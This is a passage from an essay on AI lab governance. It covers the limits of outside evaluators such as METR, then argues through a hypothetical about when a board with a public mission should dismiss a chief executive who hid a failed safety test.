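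Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had begun that work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments whose basis stays hidden.

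Independence is another problem. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators it is also bringing in, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is small, has close social ties to lab employees, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weak on that last point, since a bank can't end its examiners' access.

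Redaction matters much less to directors, who can legally see everything the company has. OpenAI has agreed that Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to the committee directly. This is the clearest route around executives in any of the published terms, and OpenAI could let its own employees use it too.

### Whether a board should be able to overrule its staff

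A well-informed board may still disagree with its employees, and one view is that a board with a public mission must then be able to resist them. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust appoint directors so that someone without a large stake in the profits can make an expensive decision for the public's benefit. If employees who own shares can reverse any such decision by threatening to leave, they control the company and the public loses this safeguard.

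The opposing view is that a board can govern a lab only if people keep working there. The right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if nearly all the staff then follow that person to an investor's company. Boards are also small, and their directors usually work part-time and are sometimes wrong. If directors can't persuade hundreds of people who know the work and mostly believe in the mission, their reasons may not be good.

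Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and a popular chief executive. Two senior employees tell the directors that the chief executive hid a failed safety test from the board, and an outside lawyer confirms it from the company's records. The directors can't explain this to staff for three months, because doing so would identify the two employees and reveal an unfixed weakness in a model that customers are using. If the lab were listed in the United States and dismissed the chief executive, it would have to announce the dismissal within four business days, but would not have to give the reason.

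The directors should dismiss the chief executive. Waiting would leave someone who hides failed tests in charge of the next release, and a petition with 950 names wouldn't change the test records. The first view is therefore right about what the directors may do, but it doesn't help them keep the lab running. If they said their reasons were confidential, employees would have good reason to doubt them, because a board acting out of spite would say the same.

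The second view is too demanding if it means that the board must convince everyone, since the board can't show everyone the evidence. But it can show the evidence to a few people the staff trust. Suppose a typical employee thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the board has a sound reason for its decision, and the board's lawyer then vouches for the decision. Employees think the lawyer would be 90 percent likely to do so if the reason were sound and 60 percent likely if it weren't, because the board chose the lawyer. Their estimate rises to only 39 percent. Suppose instead that an elected employee director who has read the file vouches for the decision. This director might be just as likely to vouch for a sound decision, but only 20 percent likely to vouch for an unsound one. The estimate would then rise from 30 to 66 percent.

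An outside evaluator could confirm a narrower fact, for example that the test failed and nobody told the board. The directors could also promise to publish their reasons on a fixed date, which would make a false accusation much riskier for them. None of this can be arranged over a weekend, because employees have to elect a director and learn to trust an evaluator long before the board needs either to vouch for it.

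If 300 of the 1,000 employees would still leave, a board with a public mission should be willing to lose them, and perhaps the lab's lead, rather than keep a chief executive who conceals failed tests. The decision is hardest if all 300 would follow the chief executive to a company with weaker safeguards. The directors might then do more good by keeping the chief executive under much closer supervision until engineers have fixed the model. They should work out which choice is better before they vote, and reconsider if the employee director reads the whole file and still won't support them.
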